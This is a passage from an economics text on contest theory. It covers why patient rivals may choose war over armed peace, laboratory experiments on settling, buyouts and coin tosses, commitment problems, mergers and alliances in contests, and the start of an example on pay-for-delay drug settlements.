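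Skaperdas works out the case in which the dispute could go on forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period from now. A patient side has a δ close to 1, and one that cares only about the present has a δ of zero. In this version war permanently reduces the prize, so the winner gets φT in every period. The value of that stream today is

φT + δφT + δ²φT + … = φT / (1 − δ)

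Each side spends a quarter of what it can win on a war:

arms of each side = φT / (4(1 − δ))

Under armed peace, the sides divide only one period's prize at a time, but if talks failed they would fight over the entire future. Their arms therefore matter as much in the talks as they would in a war, and each side spends the same amount as before. After a war nobody needs to arm again, but under armed peace both sides spend this amount every period.

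When they choose between war and talks, this period's arms are already paid for. War destroys a fraction 1 − φ of the prize in every period, while peace means that both sides must pay for arms in every later period. They choose war if the future arms cost more:

δ/(1 − δ) × 2 × φT / (4(1 − δ)) > (1 − φ)T / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/T simplifies this to

δφ / (2(1 − δ)) > 1 − φ

which is the same as

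δ > 2(1 − φ) / (2 − φ)

For φ = 0.8, the threshold is one third.

| Discount factor (δ) | Each side's arms per period | Value today of both sides' future arms | Value today of what war destroys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | armed peace |
| 0.33 | 30 | 30 | 30 | equally good |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 40 | war |
| 0.75 | 80 | 480 | 80 | war |

Greater patience raises the cost of armed peace because future arms spending counts for more and because each side spends more in every period when the future at stake is worth more. The loss from destruction also grows with patience, but more slowly. Above δ = 0.6, the two sides together would spend more on arms each period than the prize yields, so an armed peace would leave both worse off than having no claim to the prize.

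In the one-period model, settlement was worse than war only if γ exceeded 2 − φ, which seemed unusual. In the repeated model this case is ordinary, because splitting the gains from peace amounts to giving arms a weight of φ/(1 − δ) in dividing this period's prize. That weight exceeds 2 − φ exactly when δ is above the threshold for war.

The model predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. If a period is a year and δ is 0.95, equal rivals would keep an armed peace only if war would destroy more than 90 percent of the prize, and would otherwise fight at once. With φ at 0.8, each would spend four times the prize's yearly value on arms. Many rivals have lived in armed peace for decades while spending far less. *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2019) reports that the world spent 2.2 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2017. The model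 exaggerates partly because it assumes that a single war settles everything and that the rivals cannot build trust.

### Why the usual argument for patience does not apply

McBride and Skaperdas (2014) point out in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* that patience encourages cooperation only if a cheated partner can retaliate. Economists usually expect patient people to cooperate more because someone who cheats gains today but loses the partner's cooperation later, and a patient person minds that loss more. But if a war eliminates the loser, the winner has no retaliation to fear.

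Skaperdas adds that the usual argument shows only that cooperation is one of many possible outcomes between patient rivals. The argument also requires each side to trust the other to follow a complicated plan of rewards and punishments. He thinks such trust is hard to sustain between enemies who cannot make an enforceable agreement to disarm.

McBride and Skaperdas use a slightly different model, in which war damages the prize only in the period when it takes place. They first fix the amount that each side must spend on arms. If p is the chance that the dispute continues for another period, which plays the same part as the discount factor, the rivals prefer war when p exceeds

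prize destroyed / (both sides' arms per period + prize destroyed)

With a prize of 100, arms of 30 each and destruction of 30, this threshold is 30/90, or one third. War can break out even if the two sides are identical in every respect, neither is growing stronger or weaker, and both have enough money to buy off the other.

When rivals choose how much to arm, patience has a stronger effect. If war would destroy half of one period's prize, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what each side spends. War also becomes more likely as decisiveness rises. With φ = 0.8, the threshold given by the formula falls from 0.37 at r = 0.5 to 0.26 at r = 1, because rivals in a more decisive contest spend more on arms and so save more by ending it.

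### The split-or-flip experiment

McBride and Skaperdas tested the version with fixed arms on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students faced a prize of 100 per round and each paid 30 for arms, which the instructions called a standard fee. They then chose between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each received half the prize minus the fee, or 20, in every round. If either chose to flip, a fair random draw picked the winner, who received 40 in the first round after subtracting the fee and 30 in damage, while the loser lost the 30 fee. In any later round, the winner received the full 100, the loser received nothing, and neither paid for arms.

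Each student chose once per match, and a computer then determined at random whether there would be another round. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the students knew it before choosing. Pedro Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in an earlier experiment with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats. His subjects cooperated more when another round was more likely.

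| Chance of another round | Expected payoff from settling | Expected payoff from conflict | Students who chose conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students chose conflict far more often when the match might continue, as the theory predicts. When the chance of another round is 0.75, a match averages four rounds and 400 in total prizes. A pair that settles spends 240 of this on arms, while a pair that fights loses 60 to arms and 30 to damage.

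The results fit the theory less well in other respects. With no second round, nobody had a material reason to fight, but about half the pairs did, because either student could start a conflict alone. Between the two higher chances, the gain from fighting rose from 15 to 75, but the share of students who chose to fight barely changed. That share rose from 51 to 73 percent in one of the three sessions and did not rise in the others. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked risk, which would matter most at a chance of 0.5, where the gain from fighting is small.

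Of the 72 students, 39 chose conflict more often at both higher chances of a second round than when there was no second round. Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether a higher chance of another round had made them more likely to flip, and why. Three-quarters of the 52 who said yes and gave a reason had behaved at least roughly as predicted, compared with two-fifths of the rest. This suggests that understanding the incentive mattered, although some students may have worked out the answer only when they read the question.

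The experiment tested how students chose between war and armed peace when the costs of each were known. The students could neither choose how much to arm nor offer each other a different split, and a pair that settled in the first round could not fight later. The experiment therefore does not show whether people arm more when they value the future more, a response that accounts for much of the effect in the theory.

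### What makes an armed peace last

An armed peace is more stable when war would destroy more. In the models so far, the damage does not depend on how heavily the sides have armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same experiment, argues that it is more reasonable to assume that destruction grows with arms, and that cooperation then becomes more likely. Heavy arms spending makes peace expensive, but under this assumption it also makes war more destructive.

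Countries also have more to lose from war if they trade with each other. In the model of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, two countries dispute a resource over two periods, and each turns its share into a product that the other can use. War destroys part of the resource and ends trade. A settlement allows trade, but both countries must arm again in the second period. Trade reduces arming under settlement and raises the payoff from peace. If the gains from trade are large enough, peace is stable no matter how the initial resources are divided between the countries.

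If the gains from trade are small and war is not too destructive, peace is stable only between countries of sufficiently unequal size. Similar countries arm the most under settlement, so they would save the most by fighting once and never arming again. A small country gains a lot from trade with a large one, and the large one would save less on arms by fighting. In the Munich experiment on free bargaining, by contrast, very unequal pairs fought more often, but those students met for a single contest and had no future arms spending to save.

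Peace also depends on what each country expects the other to do, because either can start a war alone and a country that expects an attack gains nothing by choosing to negotiate. So war is always a possible equilibrium in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, even when both countries would be better off with peace. They assume that countries in talks can coordinate on the better outcome, and they call peace stable only if neither country would gain by attacking, alone or by agreement with the other.

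### Wars that went on after the facts were known

Skaperdas thinks that scholars have relied too much on hidden information to explain wars. He accepts that confusion contributed to the outbreak of the First World War in the summer of 1914. But once trench warfare had produced a stalemate, both sides knew much about each other's strength and how much they would lose by continuing. He suggests that they still fought on because each hoped to dominate the other long after the war. In the Second World War, he argues, the United States passed up the advantageous peace that Japan was seeking because the Allies wanted to rule out a comeback like Germany's after 1918, and because they were competing with one another for position after the war.

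Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average. One argument is that by then the fighters must know roughly how strong the other side is. McBride and Skaperdas add that many participants in ethnic and religious conflicts value the distant future highly because they identify with the future of their group or hope for salvation. Such people would be especially willing to fight for a permanent victory.

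These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because hatred, domestic politics and leaders' fear of losing office could also keep a war going. Skaperdas presents long-term advantage as one cause among several, and knows of no study that systematically compares rival explanations of particular wars.

The same reasoning applies to lawsuits and strikes. An owner who pays off each person who claims his land will face more claims, including some filed only to extract a payment. Winning in court costs more now than paying a claimant, but it settles who owns the land and discourages later claims. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) argue in *Why Go to Court?* that a trial can therefore be a rational choice even when both sides know everything relevant about the case. A union may likewise accept a long strike at one company because the result will set the pattern for its industry.

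Lawsuits differ from wars because a court can make a settlement binding on both parties. McBride and Skaperdas expect rivals who value the future to have more reason to build institutions that can do the same, although these are costly and take time to establish. An enforceable limit on arms would remove the yearly expense that makes war attractive to patient rivals.

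## Agreements that cannot be enforced

In a buyout, firm 1 pays firm 2 to stay out of the patent race. If a court would enforce the deal, any price between 25 and 75 leaves both firms better off than racing. If no court will, because the deal illegally restrains competition or because the rivals are states, firm 2 can take the money and race anyway. It will do so at any price, because it keeps the payment either way and racing brings it an expected 25 more. Firm 1 can foresee this, so it offers nothing, and the two firms race and together spend half the value of the prize.

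### Buyouts with and without a binding promise

Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested this prediction with 104 students, who competed in pairs for a prize of 60 under the ratio rule. They played 30 rounds, each against a random opponent. The baseline treatment had only the contest. In the binding treatment, one player, the proposer, could offer the other, the responder, a payment to withdraw, and the round ended if the responder accepted. In the non-binding treatment, the responder decided separately whether to accept the offer and whether to compete, so she could take the payment and still compete. Proposers and responders swapped roles after 15 rounds.

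| | No offers | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted offer | – | 15 | 0 |
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Offers refused | – | 32% | 29% |
| Contests avoided | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| Each player's average spending in a contest | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Predicted joint payoff | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Average joint payoff | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Responders refused 175 of the 540 binding offers. The refused offers averaged 23.3, well above the 15 that a contest should be worth and even further above what contests actually paid. Students who made low offers as proposers also tended to refuse more offers as responders, so some of them may have preferred to fight.

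Without a binding promise, proposers still offered something in 370 of 540 rounds, and responders usually took the money and competed. They accepted 96 percent of offers between 20 and 40 but stayed out of the contest only a third of the time. They accepted every offer above 40 and still competed more than half the time. On these averages, a proposer who offered 30 would have kept the other 30 in one round out of three. In the other two, he would have lost his 30 and entered a contest worth about 6 to him. His expected payoff was about −6, so he would have done better to offer nothing and compete.

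Avoided contests accounted for 87 percent of the gain in joint payoffs over the baseline with binding offers, but only 39 percent with non-binding offers, where the other 61 percent came from lower spending by pairs that fought. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that an offer signals a wish to cooperate. When a responder took a positive offer and then competed, proposers spent 24.9 on average and responders 22.9. After a refusal, they spent 26.8 and 28.6. The evidence for lower spending in contests is weaker than the evidence for avoided contests, because the fall in spending from 29.3 to 24.0 was only marginally significant. The baseline pairs had also spent almost the whole prize, so there was a lot of waste to cut.

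A minority of students kept agreements that nobody could enforce. Those who offered more as proposers were also more likely to stay out of the contest as responders. Some responders refused positive offers even though accepting would not have bound them. They may have disliked taking money from someone they meant to compete against, or wanted to show that a larger offer would keep them out. A proposer gains from meeting someone who keeps such agreements, but cannot tell beforehand who will.

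### Proposers who earned their position

Responders might be more willing to honour a payment from someone who seems entitled to the prize. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2014), in *Why can't we be friends?*, start from a command in Leviticus to leave the edges of a field unharvested for the poor and the stranger. They suggest that the farmer was in effect paying hungry travellers not to steal, although a traveller could eat what was left and steal anyway. This reading is speculative, but it introduces an experiment that tests whether entitlement makes responders more likely to honour a payment.

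Seventy-two students at Chapman University played the non-binding version for 30 rounds, again for a prize of 60 and with random partners. Roles were random in half the sessions. In the rest, students took a ten-question general-knowledge quiz, and the better-scoring half became proposers. Everyone kept the same role throughout.

| | Random roles | Earned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, first ten rounds | 18.7 | 17.5 |
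| Average offer, last ten rounds | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Contests avoided | 16% | 23% |
| Proposer's spending after the responder took an offer and competed | 20.9 | 28.2 |
| Average joint payoff | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Proposers who were randomly assigned the role stopped making offers as responders let them down, while those who had earned it kept making them. Larger offers led to peace more often, so pairs avoided more contests. Responders may also have respected an earned position for its own sake, but that effect was only weakly significant after controlling for the size of the offer.

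The joint payoff didn't rise, because proposers who had earned their role spent more on the contest when responders took their money and competed anyway. Such retaliation might discourage cheating if the same two people met again, but here the cheaters moved on to random partners, so the extra spending only added to the waste.

### Why an indivisible prize raises the same problem

Without enforcement, a coin toss for the patent fails in the same way as a payment. The loser does better by racing, which cuts the winner's expected payoff to 25. Better odds don't help, because whoever loses still gets nothing by honoring the agreement.

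In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes, which Fearon treated as a separate explanation of war, are a commitment problem. Because fighting is costly, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to war, even if the object is indivisible, the sides like risk or striking first brings a large advantage. For an indivisible object, that agreement can be a lottery. The sides fight because they cannot commit to accepting the result.

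Powell turned to commitment because uncertainty explains some wars badly. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the challenger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the land's value. The challenger expects 48 from war, so it would accept an offer of 48. The other state would then keep 52, instead of the 32 it expects from war. A state that knew all this would always make the concession, however large, so only a state that misjudged its rival would end up fighting. But Britain, which went to war in 1939, had become less willing to make concessions as it learned more about Hitler's aims, though Powell accepts that it was deeply uncertain about them in the 1930s. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's territorial demands that he did not "see any way of accommodating him".

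Powell's argument about indivisibility holds for the lottery, but indivisibility still matters. If the patent could be split into two halves worth 50 each, neither firm would gain by racing for the whole, since a race is worth only 25. The split would need no enforcement as long as each firm could respond to the other's attack. In this model, equal and well-informed firms race only if the prize is indivisible and they cannot bind themselves. Agreements can also fail when they are binding, as in the earlier coin-flip experiment, where many strong players refused a fair coin flip that was better for them.

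### Coin tosses that the loser can ignore

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2015, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues tested how often people accept a losing coin toss. They put 198 students into fixed pairs for 30 rounds, each with an indivisible prize of 100. In each round, both players saw the result of a fair coin toss and chose whether to accept it. If either refused, they entered a contest under the ratio rule.

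In one version, every pair saw the toss. In another, the toss took place only if both players asked for it. In a third, both players again had to ask, and each paid 5 if the toss took place. In theory, the loser will never agree, so nobody should pay to see a toss. The table covers rounds 5 to 29, because behaviour took a few rounds to settle and changed again at the end.

| | Toss automatic | Toss by choice, free | Toss by choice, 5 each |
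|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Contests avoided | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Each player's average spending in a contest | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Average payoff per player | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Losers accepted the result more than half the time in every version. In the earlier experiment, where the coin flip was binding, nearly equal pairs avoided 60 percent of contests, slightly more than the 54 percent here. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but meeting the same partner for 30 rounds seems to have prevented many of the contests that enforcement would have.

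Kimbrough and colleagues considered several reasons why losers who had paid for a toss accepted it more often. If choosing the procedure made it more legitimate, a free choice should also have helped, but it did not. Fear of retaliation doesn't fit well either, since in the version with a fee the losers, not the winners, spent more after a disagreement. The data best fit the explanation that paying shows a willingness to cooperate, which a free choice does not.

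They conclude that designers of such procedures should consider charging a fee to enter them. The fee probably worked mostly by selection, since people who intended to ignore a bad result had little reason to pay for the toss. It also kept most pairs from tossing, and contests became more common. A fee therefore helps to identify partners who will keep a deal, but it may not create more of them. Five pairs in the version with a fee didn't need the coin, because they fought in every round but spent so little that together they earned more than 90, the most a pair could earn by paying for the toss and accepting the result.

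### When the winner of the draw takes control

Some draws, unlike those considered so far, change the balance of strength. Whoever wins a throne, for example, may gain the army and the treasury with it. Suppose control makes each unit of the winner's effort count three times as much as the loser's. By the formula for unequal rivals, a loser who contests the result expects 6.25 instead of 25, and the winner expects 56.25. Before the draw, each side expects the average of the two, 31.25, which is more than the 25 from an ordinary contest, even if the loser is certain to fight. If control multiplies the winner's strength by nine, the loser expects only 1 and each side expects 41 beforehand.

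A draw of this kind therefore helps even if nobody can make a binding promise, and a small penalty is enough to make the loser accept the result. But this works only if control passes to the winner without the loser's help. A king who loses a toss for his throne still commands his guards until he hands them over. Similarly, when armies agreed to settle a battle by single combat between champions, an example Kimbrough and colleagues mention, the side whose champion died still had its army.

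The loser's best time to fight is then before the handover. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute land that will yield 100 this year and 500 in later years. War at any time would destroy a fifth of the remaining value. Each state has an even chance of winning a war today, so each expects 240 from it. A has won a draw for a fortress that would raise its chance of winning any later war to 95 percent. Once A holds the fortress, it could expect 380 from a war over the later years, so B cannot count on more than 120 of the 500. Even if A gives up all of this year's 100, B can count on at most 220, so it prefers to fight now. A could promise B a larger share later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

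If the fortress raised A's chance only to 75 percent, B could get up to 200 later and 100 now, so a settlement would be possible. Powell attributes three kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power: preventive wars, wars in which striking first brings an advantage, and wars over objects that affect future bargaining power. His examples of such objects are Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. If two sides drew lots for an object like this, the winner would have to worry that the loser won't hand it over, and the loser that the winner will use it to demand more.

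### Repeated dealings

Rivals without a court can sometimes rely on the value of their future dealings. Suppose a new patent worth 100 comes up every year, the firms toss a coin for each one, and they go back to racing for good if either breaks the agreement. As before, δ is the value today of one unit received a year from now. A firm that loses this year's toss and accepts it gets nothing now and expects 50 in every later year. If it races, it expects 25 this year and every year after. It accepts if

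50δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 25 / (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least one half. Cheating pays more if the loser can do its research in secret and win the 100 while the other firm spends nothing. Accepting is then worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.8. The table compares this with two other deals.

| Deal repeated every year | Lowest δ if the rival can respond | Lowest δ if cheating takes the rival by surprise |
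|---|---|---|
| Each firm takes half | 0 | 0.67 |
| Coin toss for the whole prize | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One firm pays the other 50 in advance | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A firm that has already received this year's payment, like one that has lost a coin toss for the prize, gains nothing more until next year by keeping the deal. An equal split is easier to sustain because each firm gets something this year by keeping its word.

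This method fails when the rivals expect no further dealings. If both know which round is the last, the loser has no reason to accept the result of that round's toss, and fully rational rivals would foresee this and stop cooperating in earlier rounds too. The students in the commitment experiment knew that there would be 30 rounds, yet losers still accepted the result of more than half of the tosses. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that if some people are cooperative by nature, others may cooperate for a while to keep benefiting from them. Repeated dealings also fail when losing the prize leaves a rival unable to retaliate, as defeat in a decisive war does.

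### Instalments and hostages

When the prize comes up only once, the buyer can pay in instalments. Suppose firm 1 needs ten months to make the invention and pays firm 2 a total of 50, in ten payments of 5 at the start of each month. Entering the race is worth 25 to firm 2 at first, and this value falls by 2.5 for every month of firm 1's lead. After the first payment, firm 2 can enter the race, which is worth 25, or wait for another 45, so it waits. After the tenth payment, it has no more payments to wait for and would gain 2.5 by entering.

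If firm 1 expects firm 2 to enter then, it has no reason to make the last payment, and the agreement can fail in the earlier months as well. Firm 2 can prevent this by pledging something worth 2.5 that it would lose by entering. A single payment in advance would require a pledge worth 25. Instalments therefore reduce the guarantee needed but don't eliminate it. They help little if firm 2 can do research secretly while it collects the payments, or if a latecomer can overtake the leader quickly. Payment on completion shifts the risk to firm 2, because firm 1 then has the invention and no reason to pay.

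A hostage is a pledge that its owner loses by breaking a promise. Before tossing a coin for the patent, each firm could deposit 25, which it would get back only if it accepted the result. A firm that lost the toss and raced anyway would gain 25 from racing but lose its deposit, leaving it no better off. If it could win the patent by surprise, the deposit would have to be 100. The fee of 5 in the coin-toss experiment was not a hostage, because players lost it whether or not they kept the agreement.

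The best hostage is worth a lot to its owner and little to the rival who holds it. A rival holding cash could keep it by claiming that the owner had cheated. Hostages are no use when the prize is worth more than anything the rivals could pledge.

### Outside enforcers

An outsider could enforce an agreement by holding deposits or punishing whoever breaks it. Courts enforce lawful contracts, but firms that secretly agree not to compete cannot ask a court to enforce their deal. States can often leave the body meant to bind them. Kimbrough and colleagues observe that a country unhappy with a United Nations resolution could leave the organisation, and they see a similar problem behind the failures of the Kyoto Protocol and world trade negotiations.

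Rivals could set up their own enforcer, but this also takes commitment, so those who most need an enforcer are the least able to create one. *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights* (Bruner and Boyce, 2013) reports an experiment in which rivals could contribute to making property more secure. Those who could not commit in advance contributed nothing, as the theory predicts, while those who could commit contributed something, but less than predicted. Stronger property rights reduced conflict.

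Even an enforcer that takes bribes might uphold the result of a toss. The winner gets 100 if the loser gives way and expects 25 from a race, so enforcement is worth 75 to the winner. The loser would gain only 25 if the enforcer did not enforce the result, so the winner can outbid the loser. But the enforcer could then charge the winner most of what the toss had saved. If it were strong enough to control both rivals, it could also take the prize for itself. Kimbrough and Sheremeta note that enforcement has costs, and that even binding contracts cannot prevent conflict if these costs are high enough.

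### Deals that nobody gains by breaking

Some agreements need neither a court nor a future, because breaking them doesn't pay. Kimbrough and Sheremeta point out that a non-binding payment becomes effectively binding if it is added to the prize, so that the buyer can win it back in the contest. Suppose firm 1 has paid firm 2 an amount s for staying out of the patent race. If firm 2 races anyway, the winner gets 100 + s. Each firm then spends a quarter of that and expects a payoff of a quarter. Firm 2 stays out if

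s ≥ (100 + s) / 4

so s must be at least 33.3. With a court, 25 would be enough. Firm 1 is still willing to pay up to 75, so they can agree on a price. Kimbrough and Sheremeta did not test whether people behave this way.

*Peace agreements without commitment* (2010), by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón, develops a theory of such arrangements between countries, in which a transfer of money can prevent a war that no treaty could rule out. Suppose one country owns 90, another owns 10, and the winner of a war would take all 100. Under the ratio rule, each expects 25 from war, so the poor country attacks. If the rich country first gives it 15, the poor country has 25 to lose and no longer gains by attacking. The rich country keeps 75, three times what it would expect from war. Neither country has to promise anything, because the poor country would be staking the 15 if it attacked.

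The method fails if the payment is out of the buyer's reach, for instance in a foreign bank account. It also fails if one side can attack before the other responds. Suppose the two firms have divided the patent's value evenly, and one secretly spends x to take the whole. Let q be the chance that the other notices in time to make its best reply. The attacker then expects

10q√x + 100(1 − q) − x

The attacker's best secret budget is 25q², where q is the chance that the other firm notices in time. Its expected payoff is then 25q² + 100(1 − q). If the other firm is certain to notice, the payoff is 25, and the attacker would rather keep its half. If the other firm never notices, the payoff is nearly 100. The even split holds only if q is at least 59 percent. Each firm must also keep a laboratory that it could restart quickly, and this uses up part of what the agreement saves.

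## Agreements that leave some rivals or the public out

In a contest between two firms, an agreement not to race includes every rival. With three or more, some may agree while others go on competing, and the firms outside the agreement often do better than those in it. Even an agreement among all the rivals can harm people who had no part in it, such as patients who pay more for a drug because its makers have agreed not to compete.

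### When only some rivals agree

Suppose three equal firms race for the patent worth 100 under the simple ratio rule. Each spends 22.2 and expects a payoff of 11.1. If two of them merge and close one laboratory, the race has two contestants, who each spend 25 and expect a payoff of 25. The pair's joint payoff rises from 22.2 to 25, while the third firm's rises from 11.1 to 25. Because the pair cuts its spending from 44.4 to 25, the third firm now wins half the time instead of a third of the time, though it spends only slightly more than before.

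If two of four firms merge, three contestants remain. The pair's joint payoff falls from 12.5 to 11.1, and each outsider's rises from 6.25 to 11.1.

In general, suppose k firms merge and m stay out. Each firm expected 100/(k + m)² before the merger, and each of the remaining m + 1 contestants expects 100/(m + 1)² after it. The merger pays if

100 / (m + 1)² > 100k / (k + m)²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives

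k − √k > m(√k − 1)

Dividing both sides by √k − 1 leaves √k > m, or

k > m²

Firms gain from merging only if the number of merging firms exceeds the square of the number of outsiders. Two firms can therefore gain if there is one outsider but not if there are two. Among ten firms, at least eight must merge, and among a hundred, at least 91.

| Firms | Firms that merge | Members' joint payoff, before and after | Each outsider's payoff, before and after |
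|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 22.2 → 25 | 11.1 → 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 12.5 → 11.1 | 6.25 → 11.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 18.75 → 25 | 6.25 → 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 → 2.8 | 1 → 2.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 → 11.1 | 1 → 11.1 |

After any such merger, each outsider earns as much as all the members combined. In the three-firm race, the merged firms get 12.5 each if they share equally, while the outsider gets 25. All three firms want a merger, but each would rather the other two merged. An agreement among all three is better still, since it gives each firm 33.3.

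Larger groups find it harder to reach a full agreement. If all the other firms merge, a firm that stays out faces a single rival and expects 25, which is more than an equal share of the prize once there are five firms. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, study a game in which all owners bid for one another's firms at the same time. One owner can buy three other firms at 25 each and keep 25, but a fourth purchase would use up the whole prize. Kräkel and Sliwka find that with five or more firms no owner buys another firm, even though a merger of all the firms would be profitable.

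Owners ask for less if a single refusal cancels the whole deal. With ten firms, each owner would then compare the offer with the 1 it expects from a ten-way race, so a buyer could pay the other nine owners 9 in total and keep 91. But the buyer would not want to cancel after one refusal, because it could still gain by merging with the other eight firms. An owner who sees this will hold out for more.

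The profitability of an agreement that leaves some rivals out also depends on how decisive the contest is. In an all-pay auction, two equal rivals together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, so an agreement that leaves out even one equal rival earns its members nothing. More generally, *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) found that a merger's profitability depends on decisiveness, the number of contestants and how the contest is organised after the merger.

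The partners must also decide whether to keep all their entries in the contest. Konrad, Huck and Müller analyse this choice in *Merger and Collusion in Contests*. At r = 1 it makes no difference. At lower values of r, the first units of effort in each laboratory count for most, so two small laboratories do better than one large one. In the three-firm race at r = 0.5, two independent firms together expect 44.4. Merging and closing one laboratory lowers this to 37.5, while keeping both and choosing the two budgets together raises it to 46.4. In the second case the outsider's payoff also rises, from 22.2 to 29.3.

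The merger can leave the outsider worse off if it makes the merged pair better at research. Suppose each dollar the pair spends counts for as much as two of the outsider's. Under the formula for unequal rivals, the pair's payoff is 44.4 and the outsider's is 11.1, which is what the outsider had in the three-way race. If each of the pair's dollars counts for three, the outsider's payoff falls to 6.25.

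### How allies plan to share the prize

Unlike a merged firm, which has one budget, allies with separate budgets each decide how much to contribute based on their own share of the prize. In the survey *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (2010), Bloch reports that in three-player models, two players have no reason to ally against the third unless the alliance makes them more effective. Each ally gets only part of the prize and would prefer that the other do the spending.

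Suppose two of the three firms form such an alliance and agree on how to divide the patent's value if either of them wins it. They divide a fraction w in proportion to what each has spent and the rest equally. If p is the alliance's chance of winning, a member's payoff is

100p × (w × own effort / allies' total effort + (1 − w)/2) − own effort

Working out each firm's best budget, with the allies spending equally, gives

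p = (1 + w) / 3

allies' joint payoff = 100p(1 − p)

| How the two allies share | Each ally's effort | Alliance's chance | Each ally's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By effort (w = 1) | 22.2 | 67% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Half by effort, half equally | 12.5 | 50% | 12.5 | 25 |
| Equally (w = 0) | 5.6 | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| No plan: they race each other for it after winning | 2 | 20% | 3 | 64 |

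Sharing by effort reproduces the original three-way race. Sharing equally earns the allies no more and quadruples the outsider's payoff. It also leaves open which ally does the spending, because if one spends the full 11.1, the other has no reason to add anything. Allies with no plan for dividing the prize do worst, because they will spend half of what they win fighting each other. But every arrangement except sharing by effort reduces total spending, in line with Garfinkel (2004), who finds that alliances tend to make conflict less severe overall even when the winners must then contest the prize among themselves.

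The mixed rule does as well as a merger. It rewards effort enough to offset each ally's temptation to leave the spending to the other, but not so much that the two compete with each other. Nitzan and Ueda's *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* derives the best rule for groups that cannot see how their rivals plan to share. If members can divide the whole prize and value it in proportion to its size, the weight on effort should equal the group's chance of losing, 1 − p, so a group that is likelier to win shares more equally. Together with p = (1 + w)/3, this gives w = ½.

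Groups that can see one another's rules for sharing a prize may choose rules that leave their members worse off. Suppose two pairs compete for a prize of 100. If each pair would share the prize equally between its members, each member expects 18.75. But a pair that divides the prize according to effort will win more often, so each pair has a reason to switch. Bloch describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both pairs switch, and each member in this example expects 6.25.

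A team whose members do different jobs must also decide whose effort to reward. Kuang, Lu and Zhu (2026), in *Dividing the Spoils*, model two teams that fight an odd number of separate battles, where the team that wins the most battles wins the contest. Each manager divides a fixed bonus fund among the battles, and the fund is paid only if the team wins. In equilibrium both managers divide their funds in the same proportions, even if one fund is larger. A battle's share depends on how strongly effort affects it, how close it is and how likely it is to decide the whole contest. Suppose effort matters equally in three battles, and one team has a 60 percent chance of winning each of the first two and a 20 percent chance of winning the third. Both managers then put about 39 percent of the fund into each of the first two battles and 22 percent into the more lopsided third.

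In a laboratory contest among three players, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let subjects choose whether to form an alliance. Weakly motivated players wanted to join one and let a more motivated ally do the work, so strongly motivated players preferred to compete alone. But there was some evidence that players who had chosen their alliance tried harder for it. Alliances may therefore attract the partners who contribute least, though choosing to form one can make up for some of this.

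### Paying off newcomers

Rivals who have reached an agreement may still face a newcomer. Suppose two firms are racing for the patent and a third could enter. The third firm would expect 11.1 from entering, and its entry would cut what each of the other two expects from 25 to 11.1. Either of those two would gain by paying the third firm 11.1 to stay out.

With three firms already in the race, a fourth would accept 6.25 to stay out. Its entry would cost each of the three only 4.9, so none would pay that much alone, but together they would lose 14.6. They have to share the payment, and each would rather leave it to the others. At r = 1, the joint loss from one more equal rival is always more than twice what that rival would accept, so the firms would gain by paying it to stay out if they could agree on who pays.

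Paying off one newcomer encourages others to enter. Suppose that anyone can build a laboratory for 5. A newcomer who is paid 11.1 then makes a profit of 6.1 without doing any research. If the two original firms refused to pay anyone, two newcomers would enter, and the four-way race would leave the original firms with 12.5 between them. Paying off three newcomers at 11.1 each would leave them 16.7, but paying off four would leave 5.6, less than they would get by refusing. The payments also draw resources into laboratories that exist only to be bought out. Buying out rivals works best when something other than money limits how many can enter.

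### Paying generic drug makers to wait

American drug law sets such a limit by letting only the first generic maker to challenge a drug's patents earn 180 days of exclusive generic sales. The patent holder usually sues the challenger. To avoid the risk of losing, it can pay the challenger to give up and stay off the market until an agreed date. Critics call these settlements pay-for-delay. Lawyers call the payments reverse payments because the money goes from the company that sued to the company it accused.

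Suppose a patent has five years left and a court is equally likely to uphold it or strike it down. The patent holder earns 100 a year while it is the only seller. Once a generic enters, the patent holder earns 30 a year, the generic maker earns 20, and customers save the other 50. A trial would cost each company 10.

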